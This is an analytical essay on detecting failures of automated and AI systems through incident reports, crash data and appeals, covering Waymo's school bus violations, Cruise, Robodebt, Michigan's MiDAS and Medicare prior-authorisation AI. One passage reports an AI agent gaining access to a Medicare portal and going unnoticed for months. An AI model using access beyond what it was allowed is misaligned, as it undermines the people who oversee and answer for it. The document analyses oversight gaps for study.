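A single incident report can prove that a failure is possible, though estimating how often it happens requires many cases. Reports are most useful when they describe how the failure happened in enough detail for an engineer to reproduce it.

MAUDE contains two reports about the WAVE Clinical Platform, software that lets hospital staff monitor patients' heart rhythms and alarms remotely. In both cases, the software failed to send an emergency alert to the people who should have received it. Neither patient was severely harmed. Ranking products by number of reports would put the platform near the bottom, far below the glucose monitor with 275, but anyone who reads the two reports can see that a patient could die if the same failure happened again.

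The same is true of the imaginary sepsis alert that occasionally reads the wrong patient's blood results. A control chart would need about 72,000 cases to show that the fault had become twice as common. But if a nurse notices that the potassium value on the alert screen belongs to the man in the next bed, and reports it with the time and the software version, an engineer might find the cause that afternoon. Since every copy of the software has the same fault, correcting it at one hospital can protect patients at all of them.

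In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue for AI reporting systems largely because developers cannot test a general-purpose model for every use, some failures become apparent only after people start to rely on it, and regulators know less than companies do about how products behave. They also argue that reports can reveal rare, severe failures that nobody thought to test for, and that they cost less than a permanent staff of inspectors.

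A report is most useful to an engineer when it records the software version, the information the software received, what it displayed, and what the doctor then did. The version is easy to overlook. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of radiology AI devices in which 44.9% had received software updates, and they note that records incompletely link versions to adverse events. If the nurse's report left out the version, the engineer might test the current software, find no fault and close the case.

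Requiring more reports would not necessarily produce better ones. Gailmard and colleagues warn that a broad or vague duty to report could discourage people from taking part or overwhelm regulators with poor data. They recommend compulsory reports for a narrow list of severe events and voluntary reports for lesser harms. This is sensible, but reporting a failure that hurt nobody would usually be voluntary, so early warnings would depend on goodwill.

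### Near misses

Aviation has shown that people will voluntarily report their own close calls if they have little to fear. In December 1974, an airliner descending towards Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding about when they could descend. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached pilots at other airlines.

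The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System two years later. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send their accounts to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before it shares what it has learned. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

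A near miss is valuable as a leading indicator because it can reveal a danger before harm occurs. The two crews made the same mistake, and their outcomes differed only by luck. A reporting system limited to injuries would have had no record of the danger from the mountain until the second crew's accident.

Hospitals and AI developers could copy much of this design, but two differences would limit what they gained. First, pilots usually know when they have almost hit a mountain, but a doctor may never find out that software left a warning out of a patient's notes. Second, in aviation the person who made the mistake is also the best witness, so promising not to punish them brings out the facts. When software makes the mistake, the clinician can describe what appeared on the screen, but the developer holds the records that would explain the mistake, and protecting the clinician doesn't make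 the developer share them.

ECRI, the patient-safety organisation that is building FDA's monitoring scheme for AI devices, extended its own reporting network to AI errors in 2026. A hospital that sees one strange omission in a patient's notes will probably treat it as a freak event, but an analyst who reads reports of the same omission in the same product from three hospitals can recognise a fault. The network could also accept reports about software that FDA does not regulate. Like NASA's system, it cannot produce failure rates, because it has no denominator and nobody knows how many errors went unreported.

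### Incidents at AI developers

Developers of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers without step-by-step instructions, have the same trouble noticing failures. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This was discovered only in August, and notification followed in September. A developer can log everything its agents do, which is a far better record than a hospital has of its missed diagnoses, but a log helps only if someone or something checks it in time. Legal deadlines of 15 or 30 days that start when a company learns of an incident put pressure on it to report what it has found, but they do little to speed up discovery because they don't limit the time before the company learns of the incident.

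## Crash records of driverless cars

Driverless taxis have the richest outcome data of any high-stakes AI system. Somebody nearly always notices when a car hits something, whereas a developer can overlook a misbehaving AI agent for months. The cars' sensors record each collision, and US rules require operators to report it. The miles driven also provide a denominator for calculating crash rates, which reports about medical devices lack. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes the most data. According to its data page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That month, Waymo (2026) reported that the fleet was driving more than four million miles a week.

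### How Waymo compares its cars with people

Waymo gets data on its own crashes from the reports it must send to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, and data on human drivers' crashes from police records. The two sources cover different kinds of crashes, because companies must report minor damage that most drivers would never report to the police. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that injured someone or set off an air bag, regardless of who was at fault.

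The human rate is the number of passenger vehicles in such crashes divided by the miles that passenger vehicles drove in the same counties. It leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven little. Waymo then makes two corrections.

The first correction is for crashes that never reach the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes by about 47% (1 / 0.68 ≈ 1.47). It doesn't correct the rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy air bags.

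The second adjustment accounts for where the cars drive. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8. If the taxis do 70% of their driving in the centre, the fair comparison is with 4.8, the average people would have if they drove in the same places. Waymo does this calculation using many small areas of each city.

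Waymo counts a crash each time one of its own cars is in one, so its crash rate should be compared with the rate at which vehicles are involved in crashes nationally. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, or 1.9 per million miles, involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 3.3 per million miles. It is easy to use the 1.9 figure by mistake, which would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

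These are the results to June 2026. The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
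| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |

The corrections account for only part of the reduction. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The serious-injury figure is based on only three crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also counts a crash in this category only after it receives the police report, which it has to request. Even if five more cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be 86%.

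Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies with the type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 88 and 169.

### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, published its own comparison in July 2026. It covers 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver.

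IIHS corrected for the mismatch in reporting by filtering the companies' crash reports rather than adjusting the human figures. Its researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted a crash if an air bag deployed, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on, they kept 22%. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes while driving themselves, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Injury crashes were 81% lower.

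The coding required a lot of judgement. But at the human rate, Waymo would have had about 200 such crashes, so the researchers would have had to discard two genuine crashes for every one they kept to erase Waymo's advantage. The comparison is also biased against Waymo, because IIHS compared Waymo crashes that people would have reported with human crashes that people did report, and many drivers don't report crashes, to protect their insurance premiums. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the announcement, adds that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. This suggests that another vehicle hits the taxi in most of Waymo's remaining rear-end crashes.

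The two analyses agree about the overall direction and disagree sharply about individual cities.

| City | Injury crashes, Waymo's figures | Police-reportable crashes, IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

The Austin figure means little because IIHS had few crashes there. San Francisco is more puzzling, since it is Waymo's best city in one column and its worst large city in the other. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable may explain the weak result. If San Francisco's police record few minor crashes, human drivers there will look safer than they are.

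In Waymo's own data, too, most of the variation in the percentage reductions comes from the human benchmark. Its cars had between 0.5 and 0.9 injury crashes per million miles in every city, while the benchmark ranged from about 2 in Phoenix to 6.7 in San Francisco. If San Francisco's benchmark were as low as the one for Los Angeles, the reduction there would be 73%. That is still large, but the difference between 73% and 90% does not deserve much weight.

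Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found 50 police-reportable crashes by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, and 10 by Zoox, but could not calculate a crash rate for either without mileage. Teoh and colleagues call the hand-coding of crash descriptions "unsustainable" as fleets grow. IIHS president David Harkey concluded that the present system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion.

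### Too few miles to judge deaths

The record provides much weaker evidence about deaths. At the rate in RAND's 2016 report, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused roughly three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo publishes no separate count of deaths, but it lists three crashes involving serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, unless a fatal crash is still awaiting its police report. Three fatal crashes would be no better than the national average. A record with no deaths would be encouraging, but Waymo's mileage would still be just short of the 275 million miles without a death that RAND's calculation requires. The national rate is also only a rough comparison for city streets, because it includes freeways and country roads.

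Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to test its effect on deaths. If its cars prevent 80% of deaths, similar to the reduction in injury crashes, it would need about 580 million miles to have a good chance of showing any improvement. At four million miles a week, it would reach that total around the end of 2027. Showing a 20% improvement would take 13 billion miles.

Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, because speed and drunkenness contribute to both and a driverless car can't have a drunk driver. But this inference could be wrong if driverless cars have a rare fault that kills people without first causing several injuries.

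### Is the average driver the right comparison?

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so critics can fairly ask whether a driverless car should have to beat a sober, attentive driver. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles attentive drivers cover. Using the stricter benchmark would not overturn the result for serious injuries. If impaired and inattentive drivers caused half of the serious-injury crashes while covering hardly any of the miles, the expected number would fall from 58 to 29, and Waymo's three would still be 90% lower.

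Some of the benefit might come from the car rather than the driving. Waymo's taxis are recent models, and they sometimes travel with nobody inside to injure. Waymo points out that an air bag deploys whether or not anyone is in the car, and air bag crashes fell as much as injury crashes. It also cites research with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, to address the age of the cars. Claims for bodily injury were 92% lower than for human drivers as a whole, and 90% lower than for people driving models from 2018 to 2021.

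Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't match its miles to human miles by time of day because the public mileage data are annual averages. It also pools every version of its software. As Waymo says, splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group, but pooling means that a dangerous release that ran for two months would add little to the total. The figures also don't separate the software's performance from the help it gets from people, since a car that meets something confusing can ask a remote member of staff for information.

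### What Cruise left out

All of these comparisons rely on companies to describe their own crashes accurately. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about six metres. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA described the collision but omitted the dragging.

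California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of that year.

A table of crash rates would have counted this as one serious crash whether or not Cruise mentioned the dragging. For a regulator, the omission was critical because the dragging exposed a fault that other Cruise cars could repeat. A human driver had started the accident, and any car might have struck a woman thrown in front of it, but Cruise's software then failed to recognise that she was under the vehicle.

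### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas, as in other American states, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be about to cross. Waymo's cars in Austin repeatedly drove past such buses from the start of the school year in August 2025.

Cameras carried by every Austin school bus recorded the Waymo violations there. The system automatically sends footage of suspected violations to a contractor, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The city then mails a notice to the car's registered owner, which for a robotaxi is Waymo. In Atlanta, a television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around the front of a bus on 22 September while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of that report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives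 around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists one media report on file at that point, and no crashes or injuries. Because Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought there had very likely been other cases.

Waymo's field monitoring had also detected signs of the problem, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The account gives the same date, 22 September, for the first known event. Engineers worked out the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo's software is designed to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A new release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. A car would stop for a school bus, then drive on because the software had classified the car as being in the bus's way.

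Waymo sent out a fix between 5 and 17 November. On 20 November the school district's lawyers wrote that they had documented 19 violations, about 1.5 a week. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) reports that five happened after a 5 November letter in which Waymo assured the district that updates were in place. The last of the 19 was on 14 November, when some cars had not yet received the fix, so these five are weaker evidence against it than they seem. But Waymo linked only 12 citations to the defect, so at least seven of Austin's violations must have had some other explanation.

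In December, Waymo formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. The violations continued, and by mid-January the district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

One of the later cases had a different cause, and a patch to the way the software treats priority vehicles would not have prevented it. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car came towards a bus that was picking up children, and was the first vehicle to stop. It asked remote staff whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four before or just as the Waymo car waited and one behind it. These preliminary findings come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped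 Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate. The board has not yet determined the probable cause of this or the other incidents.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. The agency said most of the incidents had occurred after the date of the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

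### Why the crash figures showed nothing

None of these cars hit anyone, so NHTSA's crash-reporting order did not apply and the crash rate did not change. If one had injured a pedestrian, Waymo's count of pedestrian injury crashes would have risen from 7 to 8, which would have lowered the reduction compared with human drivers only from 93% to 91%.

The cameras found 19 violations in 13 weeks, or about 1.5 a week. If one in every 1,000 illegal passes injured a child, Austin would wait more than 18 years on average for the first injury at that rate, assuming 36 school weeks a year.

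Waymo still relied on the crash figures in its defence. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman, an engineer who specialises in driverless car safety, quotes the company telling an Austin television station that it has 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. Koopman also quotes the school district's police chief, who said Waymo "respectfully declined to stop operating" when asked to keep its cars off the road at school times.

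Both sides had a reasonable case. In the first half of 2026, Waymo drove about 400,000 miles a week in Austin. The district wanted Waymo's cars off the road during hours that make up about a quarter of the week. Waymo's benchmarks imply that human drivers covering those miles would have had roughly one more injury crash a month. A pause therefore had a real downside, though this estimate assumes that the miles are spread evenly through the week and that every passenger would otherwise have gone by car. But the district was asking about a specific danger to children that Waymo knew of and could fix. A good average safety record doesn't make such a danger acceptable, and Waymo could have looked for a narrower remedy, such as routing cars away from bus stops.

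On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, after she ran into the road from behind a stopped vehicle. She suffered minor injuries. This time the reporting system worked, and NHTSA heard from Waymo the same day and received the formal report five days later. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo may well be right about the braking, but NHTSA is asking whether the car should have been more cautious outside a school at drop-off time, which can't be determined from a crash count.

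### Rule violations as leading indicators

Traffic violations can be an early sign of crash risk, as near misses are in aviation. They matter more for software than for human drivers because every copy of the software repeats the same mistake. The Texas Tribune (2026) quotes Pickford, a school district official, as saying that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket but that "the Waymos were not learning."

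Violation counts, like crash counts, need a denominator. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo said that it handles thousands of school bus encounters a week nationwide and performs better around them than people do, and that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. Over 36 school weeks, that is about 280 a week, so Waymo's 1.5 a week would be about 0.5% of the total. Waymo did better than people only if its cars made up more than 0.5% of the traffic that met Austin's stopped buses, and nobody has published that share. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) sought something close to that share by requiring Waymo to state how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. It also required Waymo to state how it had learned of each incident and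 what happened in those that the crash-reporting order did not cover.

Small numbers also make it hard to tell whether a fix worked. Between mid-November and mid-January, Austin recorded five more violations in about six school weeks, excluding holidays. At the old rate, it would have recorded nine. The drop fits Waymo's claim of material improvement, but there would be about a 12% chance of five or fewer violations even if the rate had not changed. The absence of citations since March is stronger evidence of improvement, although that period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera records it and someone issues one.

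Other recalls of Waymo's software also concern the cars' behavior. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* describes one that followed collisions with gates and chains, which injured nobody. In 2026 the company recalled software that might slow down for a flooded road and then drive into the water, and NHTSA published another recall for cars that might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so it could not have revealed the construction-zone fault even if people had been hurt.

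School buses carry cameras that can record such behaviour and don't belong to the car company. Few stop signs or flooded roads have independent cameras. For most traffic rules, the best record of what a driverless car did is on the car, and a regulator sees it only if the company looks for the violation and reports it, or if the regulator knows to ask.

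## Inquiries and lawsuits over automated benefit and insurance decisions

The fault that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses did not appear in the crash record because it had hurt nobody. Automated benefit decisions, by contrast, have harmed tens or hundreds of thousands of people. Many of them complained or appealed, but governments still took years to admit that anything was wrong. The agencies had plenty of evidence, but they handled each complaint as a separate case.

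### Michigan's fraud accusations

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS to decide who qualified for benefits and who had claimed them fraudulently. MiDAS applied fixed rules and did not use machine learning. It ran for almost two years without active human oversight, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. Because of a data import fault, it often accused people of fraud without the information it needed. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency’s alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the agency fined innocent people tens of thousands of dollars.

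MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud by mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state re-examined some of them and found 93% of the accusations wrong. That figure covers only cases in which the computer made the determination (Associated Press, 2017). The state went on to review about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015, and by May 2017 had reversed 47.5% of those it had checked that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

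The results of appeals were already a sign of the problem. The state auditor found that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding, according to OPEN MINDS's *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The agency was a party to every appeal, so it could have noticed how often it lost. But the auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, which kept them from appealing in time and reduced the number of appeals it lost.

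In autumn 2015 the agency promised that employees would check the software's findings. By then FOX 17, a local television station, had been reporting on false accusations for months, and claimants had sued in federal court. The 93% figure became public more than a year later. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, was also simple software. It compared the annual income people declared to the tax office with the fortnightly income they reported while on benefits. If someone did not explain a difference, the system divided their annual income by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight.

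Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other half. Her average over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system counts A$1,000 of income in each fortnight when she earned nothing and bills her for benefits she was entitled to. Officials had rarely used averaging before, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and alongside other evidence, according to Royal Commission findings quoted in LSJ, an Australian law journal.

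The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of about A$2,000 each. It also reports that several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts.

According to Shorten in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, from 2016 people who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal won rulings that questioned the legal basis for averaging income. The Department of Human Services accepted each loss and kept averaging other people's income. Appealing to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the lack of appeals "shielded" the responsible department from bad publicity.

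Ms Bundy, the manager of the department's appeals branch, told the Royal Commission that she had read neither the key ruling nor the 2014 legal advice that averaging would be unlawful. The New Daily quotes her as explaining that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per employee. Even a random sample of 130 would probably have shown that the tribunal kept rejecting the same method.

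Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government did not stop raising debts based solely on averages until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). A recipient, Deanna Amato, had challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the government conceded that it was unlawful. The Royal Commission reported in 2023, and the Australian Government accepted in its response that institutional checks should have ended the scheme long before the court ruled.

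### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit towards the cost of childcare, and the tax authority may later reclaim the money. From 2013 the tax authority used a machine-learning model to score applications for risk, and staff checked those with the highest scores by hand. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory.

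The model was only part of the problem. When investigators suspected a childminding agency, they also stopped benefits for whole groups of parents who used it. Officials applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis, so a parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid a few hundred euros of her own share might have to repay the full €10,000.

Parents often lost their appeals, so the Dutch tax authority's record in court misleadingly suggested that most of its decisions were sound. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted the all-or-nothing interpretation until October 2019. Unlike the Australian tribunal, which recognised the error but was ignored by the department, the Dutch courts endorsed the error, so their rulings labelled wrong decisions as correct.

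In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation. One of the authority's lawyers also advised that it had acted wrongly, but the authority did not follow her advice. Journalists and members of parliament needed two more years to establish how many families were affected. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* that the government, parliament and the courts had all failed these parents. The cabinet resigned the following month.

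### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

The main US dispute over an insurer's algorithm has so far produced no findings about whether its decisions were right. Many older Americans get Medicare, their public health insurance, through a private version called Medicare Advantage. In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, and its subsidiary naviHealth. The plaintiffs allege that the companies used an artificial intelligence program called nH Predict to deny care that the patients' insurance covered, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The program estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

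The complaint alleges that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Neither figure is a court finding.

In February 2025 a judge dismissed some of the claims against UnitedHealth and let others proceed. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, the remaining claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept a promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The patients could therefore win without anyone establishing how often the denials were wrong. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a broad set of documents, a sign that such cases are gaining ground, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. That August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth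 could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

### What a successful appeal can show

The complaint's 90% figure is the success rate of appeals, and the share of all denials that were wrong could be lower or higher. Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials, patients appeal 1 in 500 of them, and 90% of the appeals succeed. That is 180 successes in 200 appeals, and nobody has checked the other 99,800 denials. The share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the unchecked denials were right, to 99.98%, if all of them were wrong.

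In general, if patients appeal a share *a* of denials and a share *s* of those appeals succeed, the true share of wrong denials lies between

a × s and a × s + (1 − a)

The gap between the two limits is 1 − *a*, so it depends on how many people appeal but not on how often they win.

| Denials appealed | Appeals that succeed | Lowest possible share wrong | Highest possible share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
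| 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% | 99% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% | 45% | 95% |

The problem resembles selective labels in bail and lending, except that here the people who receive the decisions determine which ones get checked.

Narrowing the range requires an assumption about those who did not appeal. If people appeal when they have a strong case, as an insurer might argue, then the error rate among the other denials is lower and the overall rate is 90% or less, which is still too wide a range to be much help. The assumption also fails if people with strong cases are too ill to appeal, never receive a proper notice, or decide that A$2,000 is not worth a legal fight. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes recipients who could not answer the department's letters because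 of disability or distress.

In Michigan, the success rate of appeals turned out to be a good guide to how often the computer's accusations were wrong. People won 92% of their appeals, and the state later found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. The match may be partly luck, since the two figures cover different sets of cases, and nobody could have known about it before the state's review.

### Auditing the decisions nobody appealed

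An insurer or regulator can measure the error rate among unappealed denials instead of assuming it, by drawing 400 of them at random and asking independent experts to decide each case afresh. Suppose the experts find that 120 (30%) were wrong. Allowing for chance, between about 26% and 35% of all 100,000 denials were then wrong. The audit narrows the possible range from nearly 100 percentage points to nine, and it suggests that the insurer made about 30,000 wrong denials, of which appeals corrected 180.

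At half an hour a case, reviewing 400 cases would take only 200 hours, and the number needed hardly changes if the insurer issues ten million denials instead of 100,000. Even 50 cases with 15 errors would narrow the range to roughly 18% to 44%. If the experts found no errors among the 400, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1% on the overall error rate.

The experts must judge each case by its facts, not by the institution's method. An auditor who checked Robodebt debts by dividing annual income by 26 would have approved every one. To find the errors, she would have needed payslips or bank records for the fortnights in question. Dutch auditors who followed the courts' reading of the law would have made the same mistake. Including some approved requests also helps, because reviewers then cannot assume that the insurer denied every case.

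Missing information widens the range again. If the auditors can obtain records for only 300 of the 400 cases and find 90 errors, the error rate in the sample could be from 22.5% to 47.5%, depending on how many of the 100 unchecked cases also contain errors. An audit therefore needs staff to phone people and track down missing records.

### AI in insurance authorisation today

Prior authorisation is an insurer's decision, made before treatment, about whether to pay for it. Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million such decisions in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Some insurers use AI to speed up these reviews, but their published figures do not separate decisions made with AI from those made without it.

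Many insurers had to publish their denial rates by March 2026. Becker's Payer Issues' *Where prior authorization stands* reports an analysis of the 2025 data by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of prior authorization requests. Appeals were rare, and 67% succeeded. The success rate was 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% for plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces.

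But insurers do not have to publish the number of requests and appeals, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*. Without the number of appeals, readers cannot calculate even the very wide limits in the table above.

### Medicare's 2026 pilot

Traditional Medicare, the public version, has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. One technology company in each state reviews requests for procedures such as steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes. CMS has grounds to suspect waste, because average spending per skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to Financial Express'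 *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

CMS's *WISeR Model RFA*, which invited companies to apply, allows software to approve a request by itself but requires a clinician to review every denial. This rule prevents fully automated denials like those in Michigan, but it offers less protection if a busy clinician tends to accept whatever the software recommends.

The companies earn money from denials, under a formula in CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026). For each denial that qualifies for payment, CMS takes the average cost of the procedure in the area, reduces it by the percentage of claims that Medicare already denied before the pilot, and pays the company 25% of the result. For a $2,000 procedure with a 3% earlier denial rate, that is $485. A company with the lowest quality score loses 10% of its payment and gets $436.50. If its low standards let it issue 12% more qualifying denials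 than a company with a perfect score, it would earn slightly more.

CMS can also withhold payment, demand a corrective plan or expel a company. A company isn't paid for a denial if it reverses the decision after the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days, or if the patient or doctor wins an appeal. This discourages wrong denials only to the extent that people contest them, because the company keeps the payment for an uncontested denial even if it was wrong. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, quotes a warning by CMS's actuary that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

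CMS planned better checks than those in Michigan or Australia. The RFA provides for regular audits of whether decisions follow Medicare's coverage rules, surveys of patients and doctors, and monitoring of hospital admissions, emergency visits and deaths. CMS has been slow to publish the results. In a June 2026 letter, members of Congress asked CMS for each state's denial and appeal rates (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). According to TELCOR, a billing software company, they complained in the letter that CMS had released no comprehensive data.

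Much of what is known about the pilot's early months comes from records that EFF, a digital-rights group that opposes the pilot's current design, obtained by suing CMS. The records show that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix, the Washington contractor, denied more than it approved. The Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request until its software was ready, so a high approval rate there would not have been evidence of accurate reviews.

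CMS had noticed some of this itself. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March, including one that questioned Virtix's "denial patterns". This response was much faster than the one to Robodebt. Hanson also notes that the letters do not establish that any patient lost necessary care.

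### Which outcomes count as failures

Robodebt's planners expected to collect more than A$1 billion, and the department counted the money it recovered rather than the money people actually owed. When a man paid a false debt because he could no longer find his old payslips, his payment made the scheme look more effective. A tribunal reversal meant only that the department collected a little less. More data of this kind would not have exposed the error.

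The pilot's denial rate similarly leaves out delay. CMS expects a decision within three days, but EFF found a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. If the company had eventually approved it, the request would have counted as an approval. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals that Hanson cites, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to receive within about two weeks. CMS includes timeliness in its quality scores, but those scores can reduce a company's pay by at most 10%.

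A study in JAMA compared the pilot's six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Relative to the other states, steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other covered services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services that did not need authorisation, so the pilot probably caused the fall. Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said they could not yet tell whether the missing care had been wasteful or necessary.

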